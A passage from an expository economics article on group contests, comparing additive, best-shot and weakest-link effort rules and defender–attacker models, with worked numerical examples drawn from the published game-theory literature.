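Winning more often usually takes more effort, and the opponent also reacts. In the additive example with equal stakes, unity raises the members' combined payoff from 0.64 to 1, while the opponent's falls from 2.56 to 1. But against an opponent with a stake of 16, unity lowers the members' combined payoff from 0.18 to 0.16, even though it raises their chance of winning from 6 to 20 per cent. The group's effort rises from 0.06 to 0.64, and the opponent responds by raising its own from 0.89 to 2.56.

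The weakest-link group stuck at an effort of 0.04 shows the same problem. Each member nets 0.06 at that effort but only 0.04 at the better-coordinated effort of 0.16, because the opponent raises its effort from 0.36 to 0.64. The members would gain from coordinating if the opponent's effort stayed at 0.36.

Dasgupta and Neogi find that fragmentation can benefit a community even though it reduces the community's share of the public good, but this requires rather special preferences. When the harm from losing rises more slowly than the cube of the share lost, further division always hurts a community that already has two or more factions of equal size. Fragmentation is certain to help only when much more of the harm comes from losing the last part of the good. The result in the example with a stake of 16 arises for a different reason, because the last step to a single command provokes a much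 stronger response from the opponent.

Whether division is harmful therefore depends partly on whose interests count. If outsiders have a large interest in the group's victory, the chance of winning is the better measure. The effort that the members and the opponent save must be weighed against any reduction in that chance if only the members' own interests count.

### If effort becomes more expensive

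Now suppose that an effort of x costs both the members and the opponent x² instead of x. The next table shows the chances of winning for the same two groups.

| Rule | Equal stakes, divided | Equal stakes, one command | With a laggard, divided | With a laggard, one command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Best-shot | 33% | 50% | 36% | 50% |
| Weakest-link | 33% | 33% | 14% | 33% |

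The additive and best-shot rules no longer give the same results, because only additive groups can spread the work. Each of four members can supply a little effort at low marginal cost, while the opponent works alone and faces a higher marginal cost. Mostly because of this advantage, the divided additive group wins half the time. Its members still free-ride, and each supplies 0.18 when the group is divided, compared with 0.33 under one command. Division halves the group's odds of winning, whereas with constant costs it cuts them to a quarter.

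Members with higher stakes also do a smaller share of the work when costs rise more steeply with effort. The formulas in Lee and Song imply that, under the additive rule, a member with four times another's stake makes four times the effort if the cost of effort x follows x², but only twice the effort if it follows x³.

The laggard still causes a large loss under the weakest-link rule, but the fall is from 33 to 14 per cent instead of from 20 to 2.4, because the first units of effort are now easy to supply even for a member with a stake of 0.1. As in the first table, one command helps a weakest-link group only if the members' stakes differ or they fail to coordinate.

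### If the group has more members

With constant costs and equal stakes of 1, a divided additive group of 16 members is no more likely to beat the opponent than a group of four. Under one command, its chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Division does more harm to a larger group because the group's total gain from winning grows with its size, but each member's gain does not.

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, show how rising costs change this. They test Mancur Olson's claim that larger groups are less able to further their interests. Their model uses the additive rule and groups of identical members, and the prize can be fully shared, split among the members, or a mixture of both. If the prize is fully shared and each further unit of effort costs more than the last, the larger group is more likely to win. In the example with a cost of x², a divided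 group of 16 wins 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a group of four. If a single command directed its effort, the larger group would win 89 per cent of the time, so division still lowers its chance by 22 percentage points.

Olson's claim holds up better if the members have to split the prize. If the prize is worth 4 in total, each member has a stake of 1 in a group of four and 0.5 in a group of eight. With a constant marginal cost of effort, doubling the group from four to eight lowers its chance of winning from 20 to 11 per cent. If costs follow x², the chance is 50 per cent for both sizes. If they follow x³, it rises from 61 to 67 per cent. Esteban and Ray prove that larger groups win more often, however the prize is shared, if the marginal cost of effort rises more than in proportion to effort.

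How fast costs rise depends on whether members contribute time or money. Esteban and Ray argue that time becomes more precious as people give up more of it, and that money does too if they can't borrow freely. Someone with easy access to credit may face nearly constant costs. Esteban and Ray therefore expect large groups in lobbying by people on low incomes, who often contribute time, and small groups in lobbying by wealthy people, who often contribute money. The constant-cost figures would then be most relevant to organisations with plenty of money.

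They also point out that Olson's claim fits badly with the old advice to divide and conquer. If smaller groups were more effective, splitting an enemy would strengthen it. In the additive example with constant costs, breaking up a united group of four lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 20 per cent, even though the members still want the same outcome. An opponent gains nothing by breaking up the command of a weakest-link group with equal stakes, unless the members then lose confidence in one another.

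Larger weakest-link groups are more likely to include a laggard, and their members find it harder to stay confident that everyone else will do their part. If each member has a one in ten chance of being a laggard, a group of four has at least one 34 per cent of the time and a group of 20 has at least one 88 per cent of the time. If a member is independently 95 per cent sure of each of the others, that member is 86 per cent sure that all three will do their part in a group of four, but only 38 per cent sure that all 19 will in a group of 20.

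### If members can pay one another

Payments can replace a commander if the members can make binding agreements. In the additive example with equal stakes and constant costs, suppose the four members agree to split the cost of every unit of effort equally, whoever supplies it. Each then pays a quarter of the cost of an additional unit and wants the group to reach a strength of 1, as a commander would. The group wins half the time and each member keeps 0.25, compared with at most 0.2 when the group is divided.

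Getting everybody to sign is difficult. If one member refuses and the other three share costs among themselves, the group still wins 43 per cent of the time. The member who refused contributes nothing and keeps 0.43, while the other three keep 0.18 each, so every member would like to be the one who stays out. An agreement that takes effect only if all four sign removes that incentive, because a refusal would return the group to division, where no member gets more than 0.2.

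A weakest-link group with equal stakes has no such gain to share, because a commander would choose the same effort as the members already do. In the group with a laggard, the three keen members could pay nine tenths of the laggard's costs. The laggard would then act like a member with a stake of 1, and the group's chance of winning would return to 20 per cent. After these payments, each keen member would have about 0.05 instead of 0.03, and the laggard would also gain slightly.

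## What if defenders must hold everywhere and attackers need one success?

The people inside a building have to lock every door, because an intruder needs only one unlocked door to get in. Here the defence follows the weakest-link rule and the attack follows the best-shot rule. One defender may hold many fronts, like a company with a hundred servers, or many defenders may hold one front each, like Hirshleifer's islanders. A lone defender must supply the effort for every front but controls them all, whereas separate defenders each supply effort on one front and depend on what the others do. Models of these two situations differ even on whether the number of fronts matters.

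### One defender with many fronts

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study one defender facing one attacker on several fronts. Each side chooses how much effort to put into every front, and a separate ratio contest decides each front. The defender wins the prize only by holding all of them. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, restate the equilibrium of this game and prove that it is unique.

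Write D for the defender's stake, A for the attacker's and n for the number of fronts. If D is large enough, both sides spread their effort evenly, and their efforts at each front are in the same proportion as their stakes. The defender therefore holds any one front with probability D/(D+A), and holds all of them with probability

(D/(D+A))ⁿ.

If winning is worth 200 to the defender and 40 to the attacker, the defender wins 83 per cent of the time on one front, 69 per cent on two and 48 per cent on four. With four fronts, the defender exerts an effort of 16.1 on each, or 64.3 in total. The defender's expected prize is 96.5, which leaves a payoff of 32.2 after subtracting effort.

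Each further front lowers the defender's chance of winning and adds another place to defend. In general, the defender's payoff is the expected prize multiplied by (D − (n−1)A)/(D+A), which falls to zero when D equals (n−1)A. In the example this happens at six fronts, where the defender still wins one time in three but spends as much on effort as the expected prize is worth.

With more than six fronts, the defender sometimes surrenders, making no effort on any front. It fights with probability D/((n−1)A), which is 56 per cent with ten fronts. When it fights, it holds all ten only 35 per cent of the time, so its overall chance of winning is 19 per cent. The attacker spends a total of 7.7 against ten fronts, compared with 12.9 against four, yet wins far more often.

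The defender surrenders at random because neither always surrendering nor always fighting would remain its best choice. If the defender always surrendered, the attacker would need almost no effort, and a modest defence would then be worthwhile. If the defender always fought, the attacker would put in so much effort that the defender would lose more by fighting than it gained. Defending every front lightly would not solve this, because there would be almost no chance that all of them held.

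Clark and Konrad find that the defender's payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, even if the defender has an advantage at each. If every unit of defensive effort counts double, the calculation is the same as for a defender with twice the stake, so the payoff reaches zero at 11 fronts instead of six.

The attacker in this model attacks every front, although one breakthrough would be enough. In a ratio contest, the first unit of effort at a front raises the chance of winning it the most, and each front is another chance to break through. If the stronger side won each front for certain, the attacker would attack at most one front, chosen at random. The model also assumes that luck at one front is independent of luck at the others. If fronts tend to be won or lost together, adding fronts hurts the defender less.

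### Fixed budgets and Colonel Blotto

Clark and Konrad's players can spend as much as they like and keep what they don't spend. In a Colonel Blotto game, each player has a fixed budget with no other use and decides only where to put it. The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed the first such game in 1921, and the name comes from a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) reviews what researchers have learned about these games since.

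Whoever puts more into a front wins it, and ties go to the defender. Much of the recent work uses a variant called the General Lotto game, in which players only have to stay within their budgets on average, so they can overspend on one occasion if they underspend on others. In the ordinary version, a player's payoff is the total value of the fronts they win. However many fronts there are, two players with equal budgets each get half the total value, and a player with half the rival's budget gets a quarter.

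It makes a large difference once the defender has to hold every front. Let the defender have a budget of X and k vulnerabilities, and let the attacker have a budget of Y. The theorem that Paarporn and Marden present gives the defender's chance of holding out as

- X/(2kY) if X is less than kY
- 1 − kY/(2X) otherwise.

These are the formulas for an ordinary General Lotto game against an attacker whose budget is k times as large. With ten vulnerabilities and equal budgets, the defender protects all of them 5 per cent of the time. The defender needs ten times the attacker's budget for an even chance of success, and fifty times for a 90 per cent chance. Doubling the number of vulnerabilities doubles the budget the defender needs for the same level of security.

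In equilibrium, the defender draws one random amount and puts it on every vulnerability, while the attacker picks one vulnerability at random and concentrates everything there. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, write out strategies of this type in full. If both budgets are 10 and there are ten vulnerabilities, they work as follows:

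- The attacker always attacks, with an amount anywhere between 0 and 20, all equally likely. The average is 10.
- Nine times in ten, the defender does nothing.
- One time in ten, the defender draws an amount between 0 and 20 and puts it on all ten vulnerabilities. This costs 100 on average, so the average over all occasions is 10.

When the defender acts, their amount exceeds the attacker's half the time, which gives the 5 per cent. The defender concentrates resources on some occasions because a thin, constant defence would always lose. If the defender put 1 on each vulnerability every time, an attacker who knew this could put 2 on any one of them and win.

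The figures of 5 and 50 per cent depend heavily on the assumption that players must keep within their budgets only on average. If budgets were strict limits, an attacker with the same budget as the defender could spread all 10 units over the fronts in unpredictable amounts. The defender could hold every front only by matching each amount exactly, so the attacker would win practically every time. But a defender with ten times the attacker's budget could match the attacker's whole budget on each of the ten fronts and would never lose. Paarporn and Marden report that the General Lotto game approximates the strict Colonel Blotto game well when there are ten or more fronts, but their comparison is for players who add up the fronts they win. The weakest-link theorem fits best where the two sides meet repeatedly and can shift resources from one occasion to another.

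A defender can also try to change which fronts have to hold. Paarporn and Marden describe a communications network in which a message must get from one end to the other. A route works only if every node along it survives, but the defender needs only one working route. One successful attack cuts a single route of four nodes, but with three such routes that share no nodes, the attacker has to succeed at least once on each.

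### When one resource covers several kinds of attack

In the General Lotto game above, each unit of the defender's budget protects only one vulnerability, but it works equally well at any of them. Real defences are more specialised. A spam filter stops phishing emails but not an intruder who has already stolen a password, while staff training may help somewhat against both. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn give the defender several types of resource, each with its own effectiveness against each type of attack. The attacker has a separate budget for every type of attack and needs only one attack to succeed.

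They solve the game exactly for two types of attack when the defender has one specialist resource, which works only against the first type, and one generalist resource, which works against both. The defender's chance depends on a measure of the attacker's relative strength,

α = Y₁/Z₁ + Y₂/Z₂,

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the attacker's two budgets and Z₁ and Z₂ are the average levels of defence against them. The chance of holding out is 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if it is larger. The defender divides the generalist resource so as to make α as small as possible.

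In their comparison, the attacker has a budget of 3 for the first type of attack and 1 for the second, and a unit of the generalist resource is worth 0.8 units against the first type and 1 against the second. Suppose the defender has 2 units of the specialist resource and 6 of the generalist. If the generalist resource worked only against the second type, α would be 3/2 + 1/6, or 1.67, and the defender would hold out 30 per cent of the time. If it works against both, the defender does best by moving about half of it to the first type. The defences become 4.5 and 2.9, α falls to 1.01, and the chance of holding out rises to 49 per cent.

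The gain from flexibility depends on how scarce the specialist resource is. With 10 units of it in this example, the defender would keep the whole generalist resource on the second type of attack, so its flexibility would add nothing. With half a unit, flexibility would raise the defender's chance from 8 to 38 per cent. For more than two types of attack, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove an upper and a lower bound on the defender's chance. The bounds differed by less than one part in ten million in their numerical test with five types, but they have not proved that the bounds are always equal.

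### Many defenders who each hold one front

Now suppose each front has its own defender. In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, a single ratio contest between the lowest defence and the strongest attack decides the outcome. Chance enters only once, rather than in a separate battle at each front.

The table shows how much this changes the defence's chance of winning, with the attacker's stake fixed at 40. The first column of results uses the equilibrium from Clark and Konrad, and the other two use the coalition-proof equilibrium from Chowdhury and Topolyan.

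| Fronts | One defender with a stake of 200 | Separate defenders who share a stake of 200 equally | Separate defenders with a stake of 200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 48% | 56% | 83% |
| 10 | 19% | 33% | 83% |

The last column doesn't change because only the lowest stake matters, and it is 200 however many defenders there are. In the middle column, each defender's stake shrinks as the number of defenders grows. The lone defender does worst because the attacker also gets a separate chance at every front. Anyone who claims that defence gets harder with more fronts therefore needs to specify who defends the fronts, how much each defender stands to lose and whether the attacker's chances are independent.

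The separate defenders also have a problem that a lone defender avoids, because they may settle on too low a common effort. Let D now be the lowest stake among the defenders and A the stake of the one attacker who is active. Every common effort d above zero, up to

A·D²/(A+D)²,

belongs to a Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker's effort is √(Ad) − d. At the top of this range, the attacker's effort is A²·D/(A+D)². When all the defenders have the same stake and so do all the attackers, that is the only coalition-proof equilibrium, apart from the question of which attacker acts.

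Suppose defenders with stakes of 6, 4 and 2 face attackers with the same three stakes, and only the attacker with a stake of 6 is active. At the top of the range, each defender supplies 0.375, the attacker supplies 1.125, and the defence holds one time in four. If the defenders expect only 0.1 from one another, the attacker supplies 0.67 and the defence holds 13 per cent of the time. Zero effort can't last here, because a lone attacker could beat an absent defence with the smallest effort, and the defenders would then do better to match it. It can last when both groups follow the weakest-link rule.

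The active attacker may also be one with a lower stake. If the attacker with a stake of 4 acts, the highest equilibrium has an attack of 0.89 against a defence of 0.44, and the defence holds one time in three. Chowdhury and Topolyan's condition for coalition-proof equilibria excludes this case, because it requires the active attacker to have a stake of at least 4.5. The condition appears to contain a mistake, because it assumes that the defenders adjust when the attacker with a stake of 6 takes over, whereas the test for an equilibrium keeps everyone else's effort fixed. With the defence fixed at 0.44, that attacker gets 4 by resting and only about 3.2 by taking over. Their separate condition for Nash equilibria, which keeps the defence fixed, allows this case.

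They also solve two variants in which one side follows the additive rule. If the attackers' efforts add up, the strengths at the top of the range are still 1.125 and 0.375, but an attacker with a lower stake can no longer be the only one attacking. If the defenders' efforts add up instead, the defender with a stake of 6 does all the defending. Against the attacker with a stake of 6, the defence holds half the time rather than a quarter, and the range of equilibria disappears because a defender's effort counts even if the others don't match it.

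### When the attackers are the weakest-link group

Sometimes the attacking side must succeed everywhere, and the other side needs only one success. Chowdhury and Topolyan's opening example is a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree on prices. The firms operate in several countries, and each spends money to hide its part. If any national competition authority catches any one firm, the whole cartel is exposed. The firms are therefore a weakest-link group, even though they are the wrongdoers, and the authorities are a best-shot group.

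The same applies to terrorists who are still planning an attack. Every member has to stay hidden, because the intelligence agencies need to discover only one. Once the attack is under way, the roles reverse, because the terrorists need one success and the agencies have to protect every target. Chowdhury and Topolyan also mention corrupt political parties, whose members all have to keep the corruption secret from journalists and campaigners.

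In this reversed case, a firm with little at stake makes the whole cartel easier to detect. Suppose three firms have stakes of 6, 4 and 2 in staying hidden, and the most active authority has a stake of 6 in finding them. In the coalition-proof equilibrium, the cartel stays hidden a quarter of the time. If a fourth firm with a stake of 0.5 joins, the chance falls to 0.5/6.5, or about 8 per cent. The authorities now have the free-riding problem of a best-shot group, because only one of them needs to succeed.

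Defenders who can search for a plot as well as guard against it get two chances to stop it. If the search succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the guards stop a quarter of the attacks that the search misses, the defence succeeds 55 per cent of the time. How well searching works depends on whether one arrest exposes everyone. Chowdhury and Topolyan assume that it does, which is plausible for a cartel whose members all know one another. A conspiracy can limit this exposure by dividing into cells whose members don't know the other cells. Each cell is then more like a separate attacker, and the defenders have to find them all.

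### Protection that shields others or diverts the attacker to them

In the weakest-link model, a breach anywhere harms every defender equally. Many real defenders suffer mainly from attacks on themselves but are also exposed to their neighbours' failures. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal introduced the standard model of this situation, interdependent security, in 2003. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) illustrates it with airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but rescreening all the bags that arrive from other airlines is impractical, so a bomb can reach a careful airline through a careless one.

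Suppose that an explosion would cost an airline 1,000 and screening costs 90. Without screening, an airline has a 10 per cent chance of an explosion from a bag it checked in itself. If its partner doesn't screen, there is also a 20 per cent chance of one from a transferred bag. When the partner screens, an airline saves an expected loss of 100 by spending 90, so it screens too. When the partner doesn't, the airline's total expected cost is 290 with screening and 280 without it, because screening its own bags is worth less if a transferred bag may destroy the plane anyway. There are therefore two Nash equilibria: both airlines screen, at a cost of 90 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each. The incentives resemble those of a weakest-link group, although a partner's failure to screen reduces the value of screening without eliminating it.

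In this model, the probability of an attack is fixed, as if bombs arrived by chance. Chan and colleagues add an attacker who chooses a target by weighing the damage against the cost of the attack, and who can make at most one attack at a time. They assume that any site would pay for protection if it knew it was the target, and that attacking is worthwhile if no site has any protection. No fixed pattern can then last, because a known target would protect itself, the attacker would look elsewhere or give up, and a site that expected no attack would stop paying for protection. The players must therefore randomise, and the equilibrium determines the probability of an attack. Chan and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage, since such attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency reliably.

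A deliberate attacker can also make defenders spend too much. In the simplest model in *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015), each defender has one target and chooses the probability of protecting it. The attacker observes these probabilities and attacks the target with the lowest one. Suppose there are ten defenders, a successful attack costs its victim 100, and full protection costs each defender 20. If all ten are equally protected, any one can escape the attack by adding slightly more protection, so they all keep adding more until they are fully protected, at a total cost of 200. With no protection, one attack would succeed and the total loss would be only 100.

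If a successful attack on any target in the example instead cost all ten defenders 100 each, nobody would gain by diverting the attacker to a neighbour. This would be a weakest-link game, in which any common level of protection, from none to full, is an equilibrium. Full protection would cost each defender 20, but if they expect no protection from one another, none will protect and each will lose 100. Whether defenders acting separately protect too much or too little can therefore depend on who bears the loss from a breach.

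Lou and colleagues find that the waste from over-protection grows in proportion to the number of defenders in their simpler models but stays below a fixed limit in a more general one. They then let damage spread from one target to others, as failures do in a power grid. A defender's protection then shields some neighbours from contagion, which leads to too little protection overall, but it still makes them more attractive to attack, which leads to too much. The outcome depends on how easily damage spreads and how many separate defenders there are.

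When damage spreads easily, dividing the system among a moderate number of defenders leads to serious under-protection, but dividing it among many can bring protection close to the best level for the whole system. When damage rarely spreads, further division mostly adds to over-protection. These results come from approximate equilibria that Lou and colleagues computed for artificial networks and real power networks. They are predictions of how self-interested operators would respond to the model's incentives, not observations of grid operators.

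## Do the results survive mixed rules, sharper contests and hidden information?

Most of the predictions so far assume that a group follows one of the three rules exactly, that the weaker side keeps some chance of winning, and that members know one another's stakes and all want to win. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows which predictions depend on each. Most of the worked numbers are calculated from published formulas and are not themselves published findings.

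### Rules between the extremes

Many groups consist of specialists whose efforts only partly replace one another. In a research team, careful analysis can make up for some flaws in an experiment, but only up to a point. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2010), in *Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts*, model such groups with the **constant-elasticity rule**:

X = (x₁^γ + x₂^γ + … + xₘ^γ)^(1/γ)

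Here m is the number of members, and γ (gamma) sets how easily one member's effort can replace another's. When γ is 1, the rule is additive. As γ falls towards minus infinity, X approaches the lowest member's effort. The formula is undefined when γ is 0 because it contains 1/γ.

The table applies the rule to efforts of 1, 4 and 7. The last column multiplies X by m^((γ−1)/γ), a rescaling that Kolmar and Rommeswinkel mention.

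| γ | Strength | Rescaled strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 31.9 | 10.6 |
| −1 | 0.72 | 6.5 |
| −5 | 1.00 | 3.7 |
| towards minus infinity | 1 | 3 |

As γ falls, the unscaled strength goes from the sum of efforts to the minimum, but not steadily. If three members each supply x, their strength is 9x when γ is 0.5 and only x/3 when γ is −1. With rescaling, three equal efforts of x always give a strength of 3x, and strength falls steadily from the sum to three times the minimum.

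Under the additive rule, only the keenest member of a group contributes. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel prove that when γ is below 1, either everyone in a group makes an effort or no one does. When γ is between 0 and 1, a member's first small effort adds a lot of strength for its size. When γ is negative, a single idle member reduces the group's strength to zero. The next table shows the equilibrium for two identical groups whose members have stakes of 6, 4 and 2.

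| γ | Efforts of the members with stakes of 6, 4 and 2 | Total effort per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.46, 0.03, almost 0 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.33, 0.08 | 1.17 |
| −1 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.22 | 0.91 |
| towards minus infinity | 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.82 |

The additive prediction is still a good approximation at 0.9, where the keenest member contributes 98 per cent of the effort. At the other end, the members' efforts become equal, as the weakest-link rule predicts, but they settle at 0.27, below the 0.5 of the best equilibrium under the exact weakest-link rule.

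The gap arises because members have less reason to keep up their effort than under the exact rule. If all three supply the same effort and one cuts back slightly, the group's strength falls by the full cut under the exact rule, but by only about a third of it when γ is very low but finite.

Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's equilibrium weakens the claim that weakest-link groups have no free-riding problem. If all three members of both groups have a stake of 6, they each supply 0.5 at every value of γ for which the equilibrium is unique, so making efforts harder to replace does not by itself eliminate free-riding. Under the exact weakest-link rule, they could each supply 1.5, which is also what a commander in each group would choose.

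A laggard also does less harm when the rule is softer. Under the exact weakest-link rule, the earlier group with stakes of 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 and 0.1 has one tenth the odds of a group with four stakes of 1, if both groups reach their best equilibrium. It has about half the odds when γ is −1 and the same odds when γ is 0.5.

### Why nearly weakest-link groups have only one equilibrium

Cornes and Hartley study the same family of rules for public goods without a rival group. They call a good "weaker-link" if low contributions matter more than high ones but do not alone determine the outcome. Such a good has a single equilibrium, whereas an exact weakest-link good has a range of equilibria.

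Their proof derives the share of the total, xᵢ^γ/X^γ, that each person would be willing to supply at each possible total. In equilibrium, these shares must add up to 1. Everyone's share rises with the total if γ is negative, because more effort by others makes one's own effort more productive, and falls if γ is between 0 and 1. In both cases, the shares can add up to 1 at only one total.

As γ falls towards minus infinity, this equilibrium approaches one of the weakest-link equilibria, but usually not the best one. Suppose each person has an income of 12 and wants to maximise their private spending multiplied by the amount of the public good. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, everyone contributes 6. In the weaker-link equilibrium, contributions approach 3 each in a group of three and 1 each in a group of eleven. Rules that are nearly weakest-link therefore don't support Hirshleifer's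 expectation that people will settle at the top of the range.

When γ is above 1, high contributions matter more than low ones, and Cornes and Hartley call the good "better-shot". With γ at 2, efforts of 1, 4 and 7 give a strength of 8.1, which falls towards 7 as γ rises. A person then does best by contributing either a substantial amount or nothing, so there are usually several equilibria, which differ in who contributes. In the case they solve, once γ is high enough, only one person contributes and the equilibria match those under the exact best-shot rule, apart from borderline cases. The best-shot predictions are therefore less sensitive to small changes in the rule than the weakest-link ones.

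Cornes and Hartley also find that a gift can determine who contributes. Suppose two people with incomes of 8 have the same preferences as before, and the best-shot rule applies. One contributes 4 and gets a payoff of 16, while the other gets 32. If the person who expects to contribute first gives the other 4 units of income, the recipient has 12 and becomes the only possible contributor. The recipient then contributes 6, which raises the giver's payoff to 24 and the recipient's to 36.

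### Group size under the constant-elasticity rule

In the additive contest with constant costs, a group's size does not affect its chance of winning. Under the constant-elasticity rule, it can. Suppose a group of six competes with a group of three, and everyone has the same stake. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's formula gives the larger group a 50 per cent chance when γ is 1, 67 per cent when it is 0.5 and 20 per cent when it is −1. As γ falls towards minus infinity, the larger group's chance under the formula approaches 33 per cent, although Kolmar and Rommeswinkel say that size stops mattering again in that limit.

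These differences arise because the formula is unscaled. Under the rescaled version, an extra unit of effort adds one unit of strength in either group when members work equally hard, so the odds are even at every value of γ. Using the constant-elasticity rule to predict whether large groups win therefore requires evidence on whether adding a member who works as hard as the rest raises the group's strength more or less than proportionally.

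### When the stronger side wins for certain

An all-pay auction, in which the side with the greater group effort is certain to win, fits a patent race better than a ratio contest does.

Two individuals with stakes of 6 cannot settle on fixed efforts in such a contest. If one supplied 2, the other could win by supplying slightly more, and they would keep outdoing each other until winning was hardly worth the effort. The loser would then do better to give up, the winner could cut back to almost nothing, and the escalation would start again. In equilibrium, each chooses an effort between 0 and 6 at random, with every amount equally likely. Each supplies 3 on average and wins half the time, so on average they gain nothing.

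*The Max-Min Group Contest* (Chowdhury, Lee and Topolyan, 2015) shows that weakest-link groups can settle on fixed efforts. Suppose every member of two groups has a stake of 6 and supplies 2. The groups tie, so each member expects 3 from the prize and keeps 1 after subtracting effort. No member gains by changing effort, because doing more would not raise the group's lowest effort and doing less would make the group lose. The tie would still be an equilibrium if the members of one group had stakes of 60, although that group would win ten times in eleven in the best equilibrium of a ratio contest.

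No such tie is coalition-proof, because the members of either group could all add a tiny amount of effort and win for certain. The contest also has equilibria in which members randomise. In one of these, with two members in each group and stakes of 6, every member chooses an effort between 0 and 4. Their effort averages 3, and their expected net gain is zero.

In a third kind of equilibrium, one group's members always supply the same effort while the other group's members randomize. Suppose the members of one pair each have a stake of 18 and always supply 1.5. The members of the other pair each have a stake of 6 and independently supply 1.5 half the time and nothing otherwise. Both supply 1.5 in only a quarter of contests, so their group ties in that quarter and wins half of those ties, or one contest in eight. Chowdhury, Lee and Topolyan's theorem also allows this pattern when the two groups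 have equal stakes, but that appears to be a mistake. A member of the first pair could then gain by cutting their effort to almost nothing, since their group would still win whenever either member of the other pair supplied nothing.

Under the best-shot rule, sharper competition can bring more people into the contest. A ratio contest has at most one active member per group, but *The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information* (Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan, 2013) finds equilibria with several active members per group. Since active members choose their efforts at random, nobody knows whose will be highest, and each effort has some chance of counting. Their example is the briefs that outsiders file in US courts to support one side of a case. Outsiders filed more than 150 in the 2012 Supreme Court case on the Affordable Care Act.

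The table shows their equilibria for two groups of three members with stakes of 6. Each group wins half the time.

| Active members per group | Average total effort per group | Payoff of an active member | Payoff of an inactive member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | – |

Total effort falls as more members take part, because each relies on the chance that a teammate will supply the winning effort. Since this happens in both groups, free-riding makes the members better off overall. When the groups differ in size and the active members within each group behave alike, the larger group is less likely to win. The additive prediction changes less, as Barbieri and colleagues report that Baik, Kim and Na (2001) found only one active member per group in an additive all-pay auction.

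### Sharper contests between attackers and defenders

Chowdhury and Topolyan's earlier model, in which defenders must all hold and attackers need only one success, was a ratio contest. Their *Best-shot Versus Weakest-link in Political Lobbying* (2016) solves a version in which the stronger side always wins. One example is a dispute over car regulation, in which the industry is only as strong as the weakest part of its technology and environmental groups are as strong as their best evidence of harm.

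This contest has no equilibrium in fixed efforts. A tie between two weakest-link groups can last because no member can break it by raising their effort alone, but here any attacker can break it with slightly more effort. In the equilibria that Chowdhury and Topolyan describe, everyone on the same side randomises their effort in the same way.

Suppose two defenders face two attackers and all four have the same stake. In the defence's best equilibrium, all four choose their efforts from the same range with the same probabilities. The defence wins only if both defenders supply more effort than either attacker, which happens one time in six. In other equilibria, defenders often supply nothing and attackers often choose the highest effort in the range. If each defender supplies nothing half the time and each attacker chooses the highest effort half the time, the defence wins about 1 per cent of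 the time. In the ratio contest with equal stakes, the defenders' best equilibrium gave them an even chance of winning.

The defenders also gain nothing on average in these equilibria. They can do better only if the number of attackers times a defender's stake exceeds the number of defenders times an attacker's stake. Adding defenders without adding attackers makes this condition harder to meet. Unlike in the ratio contest, the number of defenders can therefore matter even if their stakes are equal.

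### When members do not know one another's stakes

Under the weakest-link rule, uncertainty about a partner can hold back two members who are both keen to win. Suppose a pair faces a rival whose strength is fixed at 1.5. Each member has a stake of either 6 or 2, with equal probability, and knows only their own. A member with a stake of 2 will supply at most 0.23. Two members with stakes of 6 could each supply 1.5 if each knew the other's stake. If they don't, any effort above 0.23 has only a 50 per cent chance of being matched, and neither will supply more than 0.62.

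Group members can solve this problem by talking to each other. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2026) reports that Barbieri, Kovenock, Malueg and Topolyan (2019) found that communication within weakest-link groups can raise effort, even though nothing forces members to tell the truth. In the example with a fixed rival, members have no reason to lie. Exaggerating their stake gains them nothing if a partner works harder than they do, and understating it only weakens the group.

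Hidden stakes make the additive rule harder to analyse because a member has to predict the sum of several unknown efforts. Barbieri and Topolyan avoid this difficulty for some rules between the additive and weakest-link extremes by letting members base their efforts on a shared random signal. In the simplest case, where two members each work half the time, both work at once a quarter of the time if they decide independently, but half the time if they follow the same coin toss. Boosey and colleagues note that this method does not cover the purely additive rule.

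Boosey and colleagues study a best-shot all-pay auction with hidden stakes. Each potential member knows only their own stake when deciding whether to join their group or take an outside option. They compare cases in which those who join learn nothing more, learn the stakes within their own group, or learn everyone's stakes.

Suppose two groups of two compete, everyone joins, and stakes are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. The average strengths of the two groups then add up to

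- 4.0 if nobody learns anything
- 6.4 if members learn the stakes within their own group
- 5.6 if everyone learns all the stakes.

A member with a stake of 9 who knows nothing about their partner supplies an effort of 1.9, because the partner may supply more and make that effort useless. If the member learns that their stake is the higher of the two, they supply 3.4 and the partner supplies nothing. This result assumes an equilibrium in which the member with the higher stake supplies the effort. Boosey and colleagues point out that other equilibria exist, as in the best-shot ratio contest, but regard this one as the most natural.

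Full disclosure is less effective here because a leader who knows that the rival group's leader has a higher stake sometimes gives up. Between two individuals, this is the only effect, and disclosure lowers their total effort from 4.0 to 3.3 in the same example. In group contests, full disclosure also shows members who should do the work, and it encourages more people to join if the outside option would otherwise keep some away. Boosey and colleagues prove that full disclosure produces more combined strength across the groups than no disclosure if high stakes are common enough for the size of the groups. Disclosure within groups always produces more strength than full disclosure when everyone joins anyway, but otherwise which of the two produces more depends on the case.

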